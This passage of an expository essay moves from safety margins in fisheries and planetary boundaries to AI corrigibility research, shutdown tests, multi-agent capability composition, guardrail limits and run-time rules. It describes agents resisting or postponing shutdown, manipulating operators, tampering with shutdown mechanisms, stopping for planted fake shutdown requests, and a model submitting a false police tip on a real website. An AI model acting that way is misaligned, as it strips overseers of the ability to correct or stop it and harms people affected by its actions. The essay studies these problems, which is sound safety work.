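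The same difficulty applies to planetary boundaries, since there is only one Earth. Their designers therefore place each boundary well before the point where they expect serious danger. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the high-risk zone starts at 450. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives the level in the 2025 assessment as 423. Such a margin is sensible when nobody knows the exact threshold, but it protects people only if the threshold lies beyond the boundary. One question raised in the 2026 assessment is whether models overestimate how well plants and soils will keep absorbing carbon dioxide. If they do, the same emissions will use up the margin faster.

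### Choosing the safe set

The required catch affects the kernel as much as biology does. With a minimum catch of 9, every stock from 10 upwards is viable. Raising the minimum to 21 limits the kernel to stocks of 30 or more, and raising it to 25 limits it to stocks of 50 or more. At 26 the kernel is empty. Any decision about how much income crews need therefore affects how many fish must stay in the sea.

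The same applies to the planet. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) describes how the economist Kate Raworth added social minimums to the planetary boundaries, because a decent life requires some use of materials. This gives the safe set a lower limit as well as an upper one. The article also defends the Holocene as a standard by noting that there is no evidence modern societies can exist in substantially different conditions. This is a good reason for caution, but there could hardly be any evidence either way, since modern societies have never lived in such conditions.

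Viability theory can show what each choice implies, but it cannot settle these disputes. When Heitzig and colleagues lowered the required plant cover from 0.65 to 0.45, the lake became a second shelter and farmers no longer had to restrict their harvests. They suggest repeating the analysis with a less ambitious safe set if a demanding one proves unattainable. That is reasonable for a harvest target, but repeated small concessions can lead to disaster, as they did at Bhopal.

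### Fish and fleets that adapt

Species and people can also change the dynamics that the equations describe. Between 1971 and 1980, hake in Peru ate anchovy at about five times the earlier rate, on average, but the model uses one constant rate for the whole period. If that rate doubled, the guaranteed anchovy catch would fall from 5.4 million tonnes to about 3.7 million. If it rose fivefold, the model would have no viable state, even without fishing.

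One way to handle adaptation is to include it in the state, as Heitzig and colleagues do by treating a slowly changing parameter as an additional variable. This works if someone knows how the parameter changes, but each new variable greatly increases the computation. Another way is to use a robust kernel that covers a range of predation rates. In Peru this would have allowed for a doubling of the rate, but no policy in the model could have accommodated a fivefold rise.

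People can shrink a kernel by expanding the fishery when it does well. Suppose the stock is 80 and the fleet prospers, so owners buy more boats, and crews now need a catch of 20 a year instead of 16. The kernel then begins at a stock of 27.6, just as it would if the fish had become 20% less productive. If a few bad years later reduce the stock to 25, the fishery can no longer recover without breaking its rules, although that stock would have been safe under the original calculation. The manager can prevent this by limiting the number of boats as well as the catch.

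## AI systems that accept being switched off

The designers of an AI system can correct a mistake in its goal only if the system lets them, whereas a fishery manager who has set the catch too high can simply lower it next year. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts to achieve a goal, will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it despite this incentive.

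### Five conditions

Soares and colleagues studied the crudest kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. They wanted an agent that meets five conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
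5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Adding a deadline makes the first condition an ordinary safety property, which an observer can check by watching what happens after someone presses the button. The second is harder to check, because if nobody ever presses the button, the observer can't tell from that alone whether the agent behaved well or talked everyone out of pressing it. The fifth condition excludes agents that are safe only because they do nothing.

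### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes. Let U_N be the score for the normal task and U_S a score that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_S if somebody presses the shutdown button and U_N otherwise.

Suppose an agent values completing its task at 10 and shutting down at 2, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Its expected utility is 6. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10% by doing something that lowers the task's value to 9, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by making a press more likely, and it might do harm on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing the button.

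Utility indifference, a technique due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E stands for expected value. In the first example the correction is 8, so the agent's expected value is 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it gives up 1 to change the chance of a press, its expected value is 9 either way, so it does not interfere with the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down on command and will not give up any value to change the probability of a press.

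But the agent fails the fourth condition. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that ignores the button is worth 10, and software that obeys it is worth 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the button. U_S may penalise this heavily, but the correction cancels the whole penalty.

The agent can also fail the third condition. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails too, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it, but they considered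 the problem with new agents central to the technique.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of that layer, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes environments with forces strong enough to break the layer. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown and makes shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escapes control switches itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper treats the objection as less serious than it sounds, and an agent that can reach its own button has no need to manipulate anyone.

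### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever its human wants, but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

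- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether its action would be good or harmful. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision gives it information about its goal.

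Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is still better than switching off as long as e is below 43%. The tolerance for mistakes shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Chance of +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
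| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

The more a robot learns about what people want, therefore, the less reason it has to defer to them. Deferring less is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

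The danger is overconfidence, because a robot that is confident but wrong has a reason to disable the off switch when people most need it. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and the true chance of +10 is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99. The robot acts, which has a true expected value of −2, although deferring would have been worth 5.3.

Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain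 only about the facts, and the mistake is in the definition of its goal.

The human's behavior can also change. If 99 proposals out of 100 are good, the human may start approving them without reading them. Deferring is then worth 9.7, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by asking, but the human no longer blocks the bad proposals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents will by default treat their goals as settled, in which case uncertainty about those goals offers little protection. It also describes the opposing view of AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, so that small departures correct themselves. No theorem or experiment has decided between the two views.

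### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 what an agent must be like to leave its shutdown button alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Thornley considers an agent that can prevent the button from being pressed, press it itself or do neither. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice. Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the result of an unpressed button, and will press the button itself if it prefers the result of a pressed one.

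The agent must have no preference between shutting down and continuing to run, but exact indifference is too fragile. Suppose a factory agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon after making 10 parts and running until evening and making 20. If it could make 11 parts by noon, it would prefer the noon shutdown and would press the shutdown button. Thornley's other theorems show that agents with complete preferences, which rank every pair of outcomes or treat them as equally good, will often have a preference about the button if they discriminate finely enough to be useful. The more patient these agents are, the more they will give up to influence whether it is pressed.

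Thornley's solution is to make the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent prefers more parts to fewer when the running time is the same, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths. For example, it prefers making 11 parts in a run that ends at noon to making 10, but it has no preference between either of those and making 20 in a run that ends in the evening. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each run length is and considers only how well it expects to do at each length.

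Suppose the agent can spend one part's worth of effort on blocking the button:

| | Chance of stopping at noon | Parts if stopped at noon | Parts if stopped in the evening | Expected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Block the button | 1% | 9 | 19 | 18.9 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of parts blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent does not, because blocking means fewer parts for either run length. Unlike utility indifference, this approach also lets designers reward the agent for keeping the button working, because the agent still has preferences among runs of equal length.

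The usual objection is that others can exploit an agent's incomplete preferences. The agent might swap 11 parts by noon for 20 by evening, since it has no preference between the two, and then swap those for 10 by noon, leaving it with one part fewer than it started with. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

A more serious objection is that the coin problem can return. Suppose a delivery arrives on half of all days. On days with a delivery, the agent makes 8 parts by noon or 20 by evening, and on other days it makes 6 or 10. If the button is pressed at random, the averages are 7 at noon and 15 in the evening. If the agent instead arranges for the button to be pressed on exactly the days without a delivery, the averages are 6 and 20. An agent that weights the two lengths equally and ignores their probabilities prefers the second arrangement,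 which violates the third condition. The natural reply, which Soares and colleagues suggested for their own coin, is that the agent should consider what its action would cause, without treating a long run as evidence about the delivery. Someone would then have to prove that the other results still hold.

Thornley and colleagues have begun training agents to choose at random between short and long runs. They started with simple agents and added language models in 2026.

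### Ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the agent's single goal with five ranked objectives:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that change what could be achieved later, measured against a range of other goals.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. Nayebi assumes that the task's value is limited, so large enough gaps between the weights give the same result as a strict ranking. Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20 and the weights are 300, 150, 110, 100 and 1. The first objective scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, which is a difference of 600 after weighting. The other four can change the total by at most 150 + 220 + 100 + 40 = 510, so waiting always gives a higher total than acting without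 approval.

Nayebi proved that in a single round this agent meets every condition except the fourth, which doesn't apply because it concerns successors. The agent waits for the human's decision however confident it is. In the off-switch game with a 0.99 chance of +10 and a human who errs 10% of the time, it gives up about 0.8 in task value by deferring. Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an obedient agent does harm if its human approves harmful plans. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever the human's information suggests that going ahead would be worse, and that shutting down is not harmful on average.

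The theorem for many rounds also covers successors that inherit the five objectives exactly, and it allows for errors in the objectives the agent has learned. However, its conditions can hold only if γ, the value the agent places on the next round relative to the present one, is below 1/9. (Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is more than four times the fourth weight, but one margin is at most equal to that weight.) Few useful agents discount the future so heavily. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the upper bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the learning error multiplied by more than a billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the error is tiny.

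Soares and colleagues had already objected to designs of this kind, arguing that a penalty for deception makes an agent search for ways to influence people that fall outside the definition of deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi can reply that, under the ranking, no amount of task value outweighs a violation, and that accurately measuring the five objectives is now an ordinary machine-learning problem. This answers worries about the size of the penalty, but not the objection that an agent will look for kinds of influence the definition doesn't cover.

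No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. This follows from the same halting argument as for access rights, and Nayebi does not claim that every agent can be checked. Nayebi states that a verifier can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation over a limited number of steps is zero. But sampling can support only the weaker claim that violations are rare. Ruling them out completely can be as hard as checking that a logical formula is always true, as in Yao's argument.

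Nayebi (2026) still judges that earlier proposals, including utility indifference, meet the five conditions only partially.

### Manipulation, successors and authority

None of these proposals defines manipulation. Soares and colleagues consider actions that sacrifice some task performance to change the chance that the button is pressed, but they point out that some of these are innocent. For example, an agent that takes extra care to make a new machine obey the button may reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press it. The question doesn't arise in the off-switch game because the robot has no way to mislead the human. Thornley's agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to delay shutdown, but it might still mislead people about the quality of its parts. Nayebi's third objective requires every statement to be true, so an agent can fully satisfy it while reporting nine tests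 it passed and omitting one it failed.

A definition of accepting shutdown cannot simply forbid the agent from influencing the human's decision, because an honest warning that the agent may be faulty is meant to influence it. The relevant test seems to be whether the human decides as they would if they understood the situation, but no single run shows what they would have decided with that understanding.

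Successors are also hard to define. Nayebi's rule covers processes that the agent starts, but an agent could leave behind an ordinary script, give the work to another company's AI or persuade a person to finish it. Requiring the agent to ensure shutdown "at all costs" would not help, because Soares and colleagues note that it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down. They add that the meaning of "shut down" is also unclear. If an agent is operating heavy machinery on a building site, stopping everything at once could endanger people nearby, while having it dismantle what it has built could keep parts of it running for days.

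The mathematical models also assume that whoever presses the off button is authorized to do so. In practice, that person might be a thief, a young child, or one of two managers who disagree. As with other permissions, it is sometimes impossible to determine who might eventually acquire the right to stop an agent.

### Rules in ordinary language

AI companies also write rules for shutdown in ordinary language. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around rules. The draft is 37 pages long and will guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

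The second rule puts obedience above the task, as Nayebi does, but it uses no weights or list of possible actions. This is partly an advantage, because a written rule against working around restrictions can apply to restrictions its writers did not foresee, whereas a formula covers only what its model contains.

The disadvantage is that two people can read the same trace and disagree about whether the model broke the rule. Suppose a model cannot open a company's sales database, so it takes the figures from a published report. From the same trace, the model has done good work if the company restricted the database to protect customers' names, but has worked around a rule if the company wanted nobody to use the figures before an audit. The code also needs instructions for a model that has already broken a rule.

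Nobody can prove that a model will follow a rule written in this way, so developers have to test it.

### Tests of shutdown behaviour

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real software developers. Six requests, each inserted at ten points, gave 63,000 tests in all. One request simply told the agent to stop, while others mentioned an emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. It failed if it postponed or refused shutdown, or carried on working.

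The models failed 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% in every setting. The signature check explains part of this good record. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without it, and a third set in which they planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agent read, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

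| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

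When stop requests carry no signature, a model that stops readily for its operator also tends to stop for an impostor. Gemini stopped for both, while Qwen often ignored both. A failure to stop may therefore be sensible caution about who is asking, and the models' explanations partly support this. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model said the request looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, but few of them had used the signature check.

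Caution does not explain all the failures, because 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed shutdown, saying it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Soares and colleagues predicted this behaviour for an agent that values its task. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause, and on SWE-bench the models gave no reason in about half the failures.

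Four of the models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions. If the tests were independent, the true failure rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the tests reused the same 50 sessions, so a type of session that causes failures could make up as much as 6% of developers' work and still be missing from the sample.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each recording came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. The developers' sessions are thus more realistic, but the request makes them look much more like tests, since their average was only 0.43 without it.

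All these tests concern the first of the five conditions. The researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run and recorded only how the models responded to a shutdown request that had already arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

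## Groups of AI agents, where safe parts can form an unsafe whole

The shutdown tests covered one agent at a time, but companies also run agents in teams and give each member different tools. A team can sometimes do things that none of its members can do alone.

### Capabilities that combine

Suppose a company has two AI agents. One can read customers' records but has no connection to the outside world. The other can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can leak them together if they can message each other.

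Spera (2026) formalized this pattern as a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is anything an agent can do, such as searching for flights. A rule has some capabilities as preconditions and others as results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set plus everything gained by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

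Let A be reading the records, B sending email, and F sending the records out of the company. F is forbidden, and the only rule is that A and B together give F.

| | Capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | {A} | {A} | Yes |
| Second agent | {B} | {B} | Yes |
| Both together | {A, B} | {A, B, F} | No |

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to produce the second. No such graph on A, B and F can represent the example, because a path of arrows from A or B to F would make one of the agents unsafe by itself, and without such a path the pair would be safe. Adding a node for "A and B" only reintroduces a rule with two preconditions.

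Longer chains are harder to spot. In Spera's travel example, an agent that understands a customer's request can also search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. A second agent can only look up the customer's profile. Together they can use the search results and the profile to work out the best price, and then book the trip. The first agent's closure has four capabilities and the second's has one, but the pair's has twelve. A company that had forbidden its agents to book flights would find no violation if it checked each agent separately.

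Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. Ann's two commands for sharing the payroll were also safe separately and unsafe together, and Leveson's account of accidents starts from the same observation. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents.

Spera also measured how common joint dependencies are. Of 900 runs from two public benchmarks in which AI agents used several tools, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. For the first, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and people checked a tenth of the runs. Results from two more benchmarks are pending. Joint dependencies were common in these runs, but this doesn't mean they are dangerous, since most tasks that combine two searches are harmless.

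Given a complete list of capabilities and rules, a computer can easily check a team by pooling the agents' capabilities and calculating the closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the rules. Spera also proposes listing every minimal unsafe set, meaning one that would become safe if it lost any one capability. That list can be enormous. If a forbidden act needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two tools that can supply it, more than a million combinations of tools are minimal unsafe sets.

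Some of the paper's other results are unreliable. Spera claims that recognising a single minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but a computer can do it quickly by calculating the closure of the full set, then the closure with each capability removed in turn. The proof behind Spera's map of everything an agent can safely acquire relies on a lemma that any capability an agent can safely add is the only missing precondition of some rule. This fails in the smallest example, where the only rule requires both A and B. An agent with no capabilities can safely add A, but B is also missing. Spera has a provisional patent on the methods and therefore a commercial interest in their use.

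The main difficulty in practice is listing every capability. An agent that can write programs can give itself capabilities that nobody listed. A company could recalculate the closure before allowing each new program, but it would first have to know what the program does. The model can also be too strict, because it assumes that agents share everything. If the records agent and the email agent cannot communicate, the pair is safe even though the model classifies it as unsafe.

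### Promises that depend on other parts

Spera concludes that checking components separately can never guarantee that the whole is safe, however carefully people design them. This is true if each check ignores the other components. But assume-guarantee reasoning, introduced by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, lets designers check components separately by making each one's guarantee conditional on what it receives from the others. The RSS rules for self-driving cars work similarly.

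Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, set out the method for safety properties. Each component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Two checks concern the component alone:

1. If the component is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is also safe.
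2. In every safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Two more concern the connections:

3. The components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each component's assumption.
4. The components' guarantees imply the guarantee that people want from the whole system.

The first check is the induction step from the traffic lights, with an input added. The company's records agent could guarantee that its messages never contain a customer's record. The email agent could guarantee the same for its emails, on the assumption that its incoming messages contain no customer records. The records agent's guarantee implies the email agent's assumption, so the pair never leaks a record. If the records agent cannot meet its guarantee, the third check fails, and the company learns of the danger before it connects the two agents.

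Two agents may each promise to behave as long as the other does. For safety properties, we can conclude that both will behave, despite the apparent circularity, if each agent's output depends only on its current state. Both agents start in safe states, so their first outputs satisfy the guarantees. Those outputs become the next inputs, which keep both agents in safe states, and so on. The same reasoning can fail for liveness properties, because two agents that each promise to reply once the other has replied can both keep their promises by waiting forever.

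### Combining certificates of stability

Capucci and Myers extend this method to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting state. It is zero only at rest, and elsewhere it falls unless outside disturbances push it up. Engineers can prove this from the equations of motion without solving them.

Suppose that one agent controls a boiler and another uses the hot water to heat a room. Let x be the error in the water temperature, y the error in the room temperature and a an outside disturbance to the boiler, all in degrees. The errors change each hour according to

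dx/dt = −x + a

dy/dt = −y + x/2

Take x² as the boiler's Lyapunov function and y² as the room's. Then

d(x²)/dt ≤ −x² + a²

d(y²)/dt ≤ −y² + x²/4

The second line holds whatever the boiler does, so an engineer can prove it without knowing anything about the boiler. Adding the two lines gives a certificate for the pair:

d(x² + y²)/dt ≤ −¾x² − y² + a²

The boiler's own correction contributes −x². A quarter of this offsets the disturbance that the boiler passes to the room, which leaves three quarters. Capucci and Myers require that the combination leave enough such slack. If the outside disturbance never exceeds 3 degrees, x² + y² eventually falls to about 12 or less, so neither error stays above about 3.5 degrees.

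If the room responded four times as strongly, with 2x in place of x/2, the disturbance term would be 4x², which is more than the boiler's −x² can offset. The sum would no longer be a valid certificate, even though the pair would still be stable. Weighting the boiler's function eight times as heavily would give a valid one. A failed check may therefore mean only that a different certificate is needed.

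It can also reveal a real danger. Suppose instead that each error pushes up the other:

dx/dt = −x + 2y

dy/dt = −y + 2x

Each agent settles down if the other's error is zero. But if both have an error of 1 degree, the errors grow at 1 degree an hour at first, then faster, much as forced sales by one bank can cause sales by others. No weighted sum of x² and y² is a valid certificate here.

Capucci and Myers leave practical software for future work. Their result applies to systems with known equations, which agents that exchange sentences don't have. Something still has to check messages for customer records, and companies often use a filter for this.

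### Whether guardrails can stop every prompt

Guardrails include filters that block certain requests to an AI model or certain answers from it. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Vassilev bases the argument on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

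The proof has these steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words.
2. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.
3. For a number n, consider statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
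4. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a statement of this form, and then prints that prompt. The only part of the program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs a longer one. So the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

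The theorem does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompt will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "invoice", and a filter blocks exactly those prompts. The proof applies because there are infinitely many such prompts, but none gets past the filter.

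Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. One case of the proof treats the checker's rejection of a false statement as sufficient, but any sound checker should reject false statements. With a maximum length, a perfect guardrail for any fixed policy is also logically possible, because a table could list a verdict for every possible prompt, though it would be far too large to build.

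The comparison with Gödel is also weak because his theorem is about truths that a system fails to prove, while a guardrail that lets a harmful prompt through is like a system that proves something false. Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms leaves some truths unproved if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could generate it. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that adding axioms only brings the problem back, and that the same logic applies to guardrails. But a guardrail can block every prompt that it cannot prove harmless. Incompleteness would then cause it to block some harmless prompts, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

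Vassilev's practical conclusion is more convincing than the proof, because language is ambiguous. A locksmith and a burglar may use the same words to ask how a certain lock opens, and a filter that receives only those words has to treat them alike, however many rules it has. Vassilev's advice to organisations is sensible even without the theorem. It is to keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have.

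### Judging programs and limiting permissions

A related limit does hold for guardrails that judge programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The rule forbids programs from ever performing one operation, called "opening the safe".

The gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program and waiting for the safe to open. But no finite rulebook backed by evidence that a computer can check will approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The proof uses the same halting argument that Alfonseca and colleagues applied to superintelligent AI. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify this program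 as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved in November 2026.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but a checker that is always correct must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Such difficulties were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. They mostly affect programs designed to be hard to judge, so they matter more if an AI system might try to deceive the gatekeeper.

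Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can work, provided it has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It may decide the remaining cases either way. For example, a company could limit the programs it must admit to those with no instruction that opens the safe or runs other code. A computer can check for such instructions by reading the program, though the gatekeeper may turn away some useful programs.

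The same approach works for an agent's actions. If a payment system refuses every transfer above $100, no wording of a request to the agent can produce a larger one, because the system checks the amount regardless of the conversation. The company doesn't have to decide whether the request was sincere. The guarantee holds only if the payment system works correctly and nobody can change the limit. Questions about who could eventually change a permission can be undecidable.

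*The AI Safety Paradox*, a post from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues for relying on such limits more than on each model's judgment. It compares a model to a bank teller who follows every procedure but cannot see that a transaction is part of a larger fraud. Banks expect this, so they add transaction limits and audits. The post recommends giving agents separate functions, restricting their access to data and monitoring what passes between them, which in Spera's terms keeps A and B apart.

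Permissions cannot fully replace judgment about language. An agent that answers questions needs permission to write text, and that permission covers harmful answers as well as helpful ones. Other permitted actions can also cause harm, for instance if an agent makes ten transfers of $100 or sends one to the wrong person. A limit on the daily total would prevent the first problem but not the second.

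### Rules that apply while an agent runs

A run-time rule checks each action just before the agent takes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, but the agent might pick another Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider.

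Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a simulated car. They also asked OpenAI's o1, an older language model, to write rules of its own:

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code | Caught 87% of risky code |
| Robot | Stopped every hazardous task in ten categories | Caught 71% of hazards |
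| Car | Prevented violations in all eight scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight |

In 58 of the 422 attempts, the agent's code did not contain the fault that the test was meant to provoke. The rules flagged about 91% of the remaining attempts. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

The rules modestly lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks, from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule let it pour water only onto objects from an approved list, such as houseplants. This protects a laptop without anyone having to list laptops as dangerous, but the robot will also refuse to water a plant missing from the list.

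These results are good evidence that run-time rules can stop known dangers with only milliseconds of delay. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers, because people wrote the rules for code from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered. The rules also checked only one agent at a time. To stop the records agent and the email agent from leaking data together, a rule for the email agent would have to check where that agent's text came from.

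### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody has written the relevant rule. Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

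In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

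Whether the model broke its instructions depends on whether a false tip counts as destructive. A run-time rule requiring a person's approval before any form submission would have avoided that question, but only if the rule's author had anticipated that the model might submit forms. A tool that could only read pages would have prevented the submission even if nobody had anticipated it, but would also have ruled out many harmless tasks.

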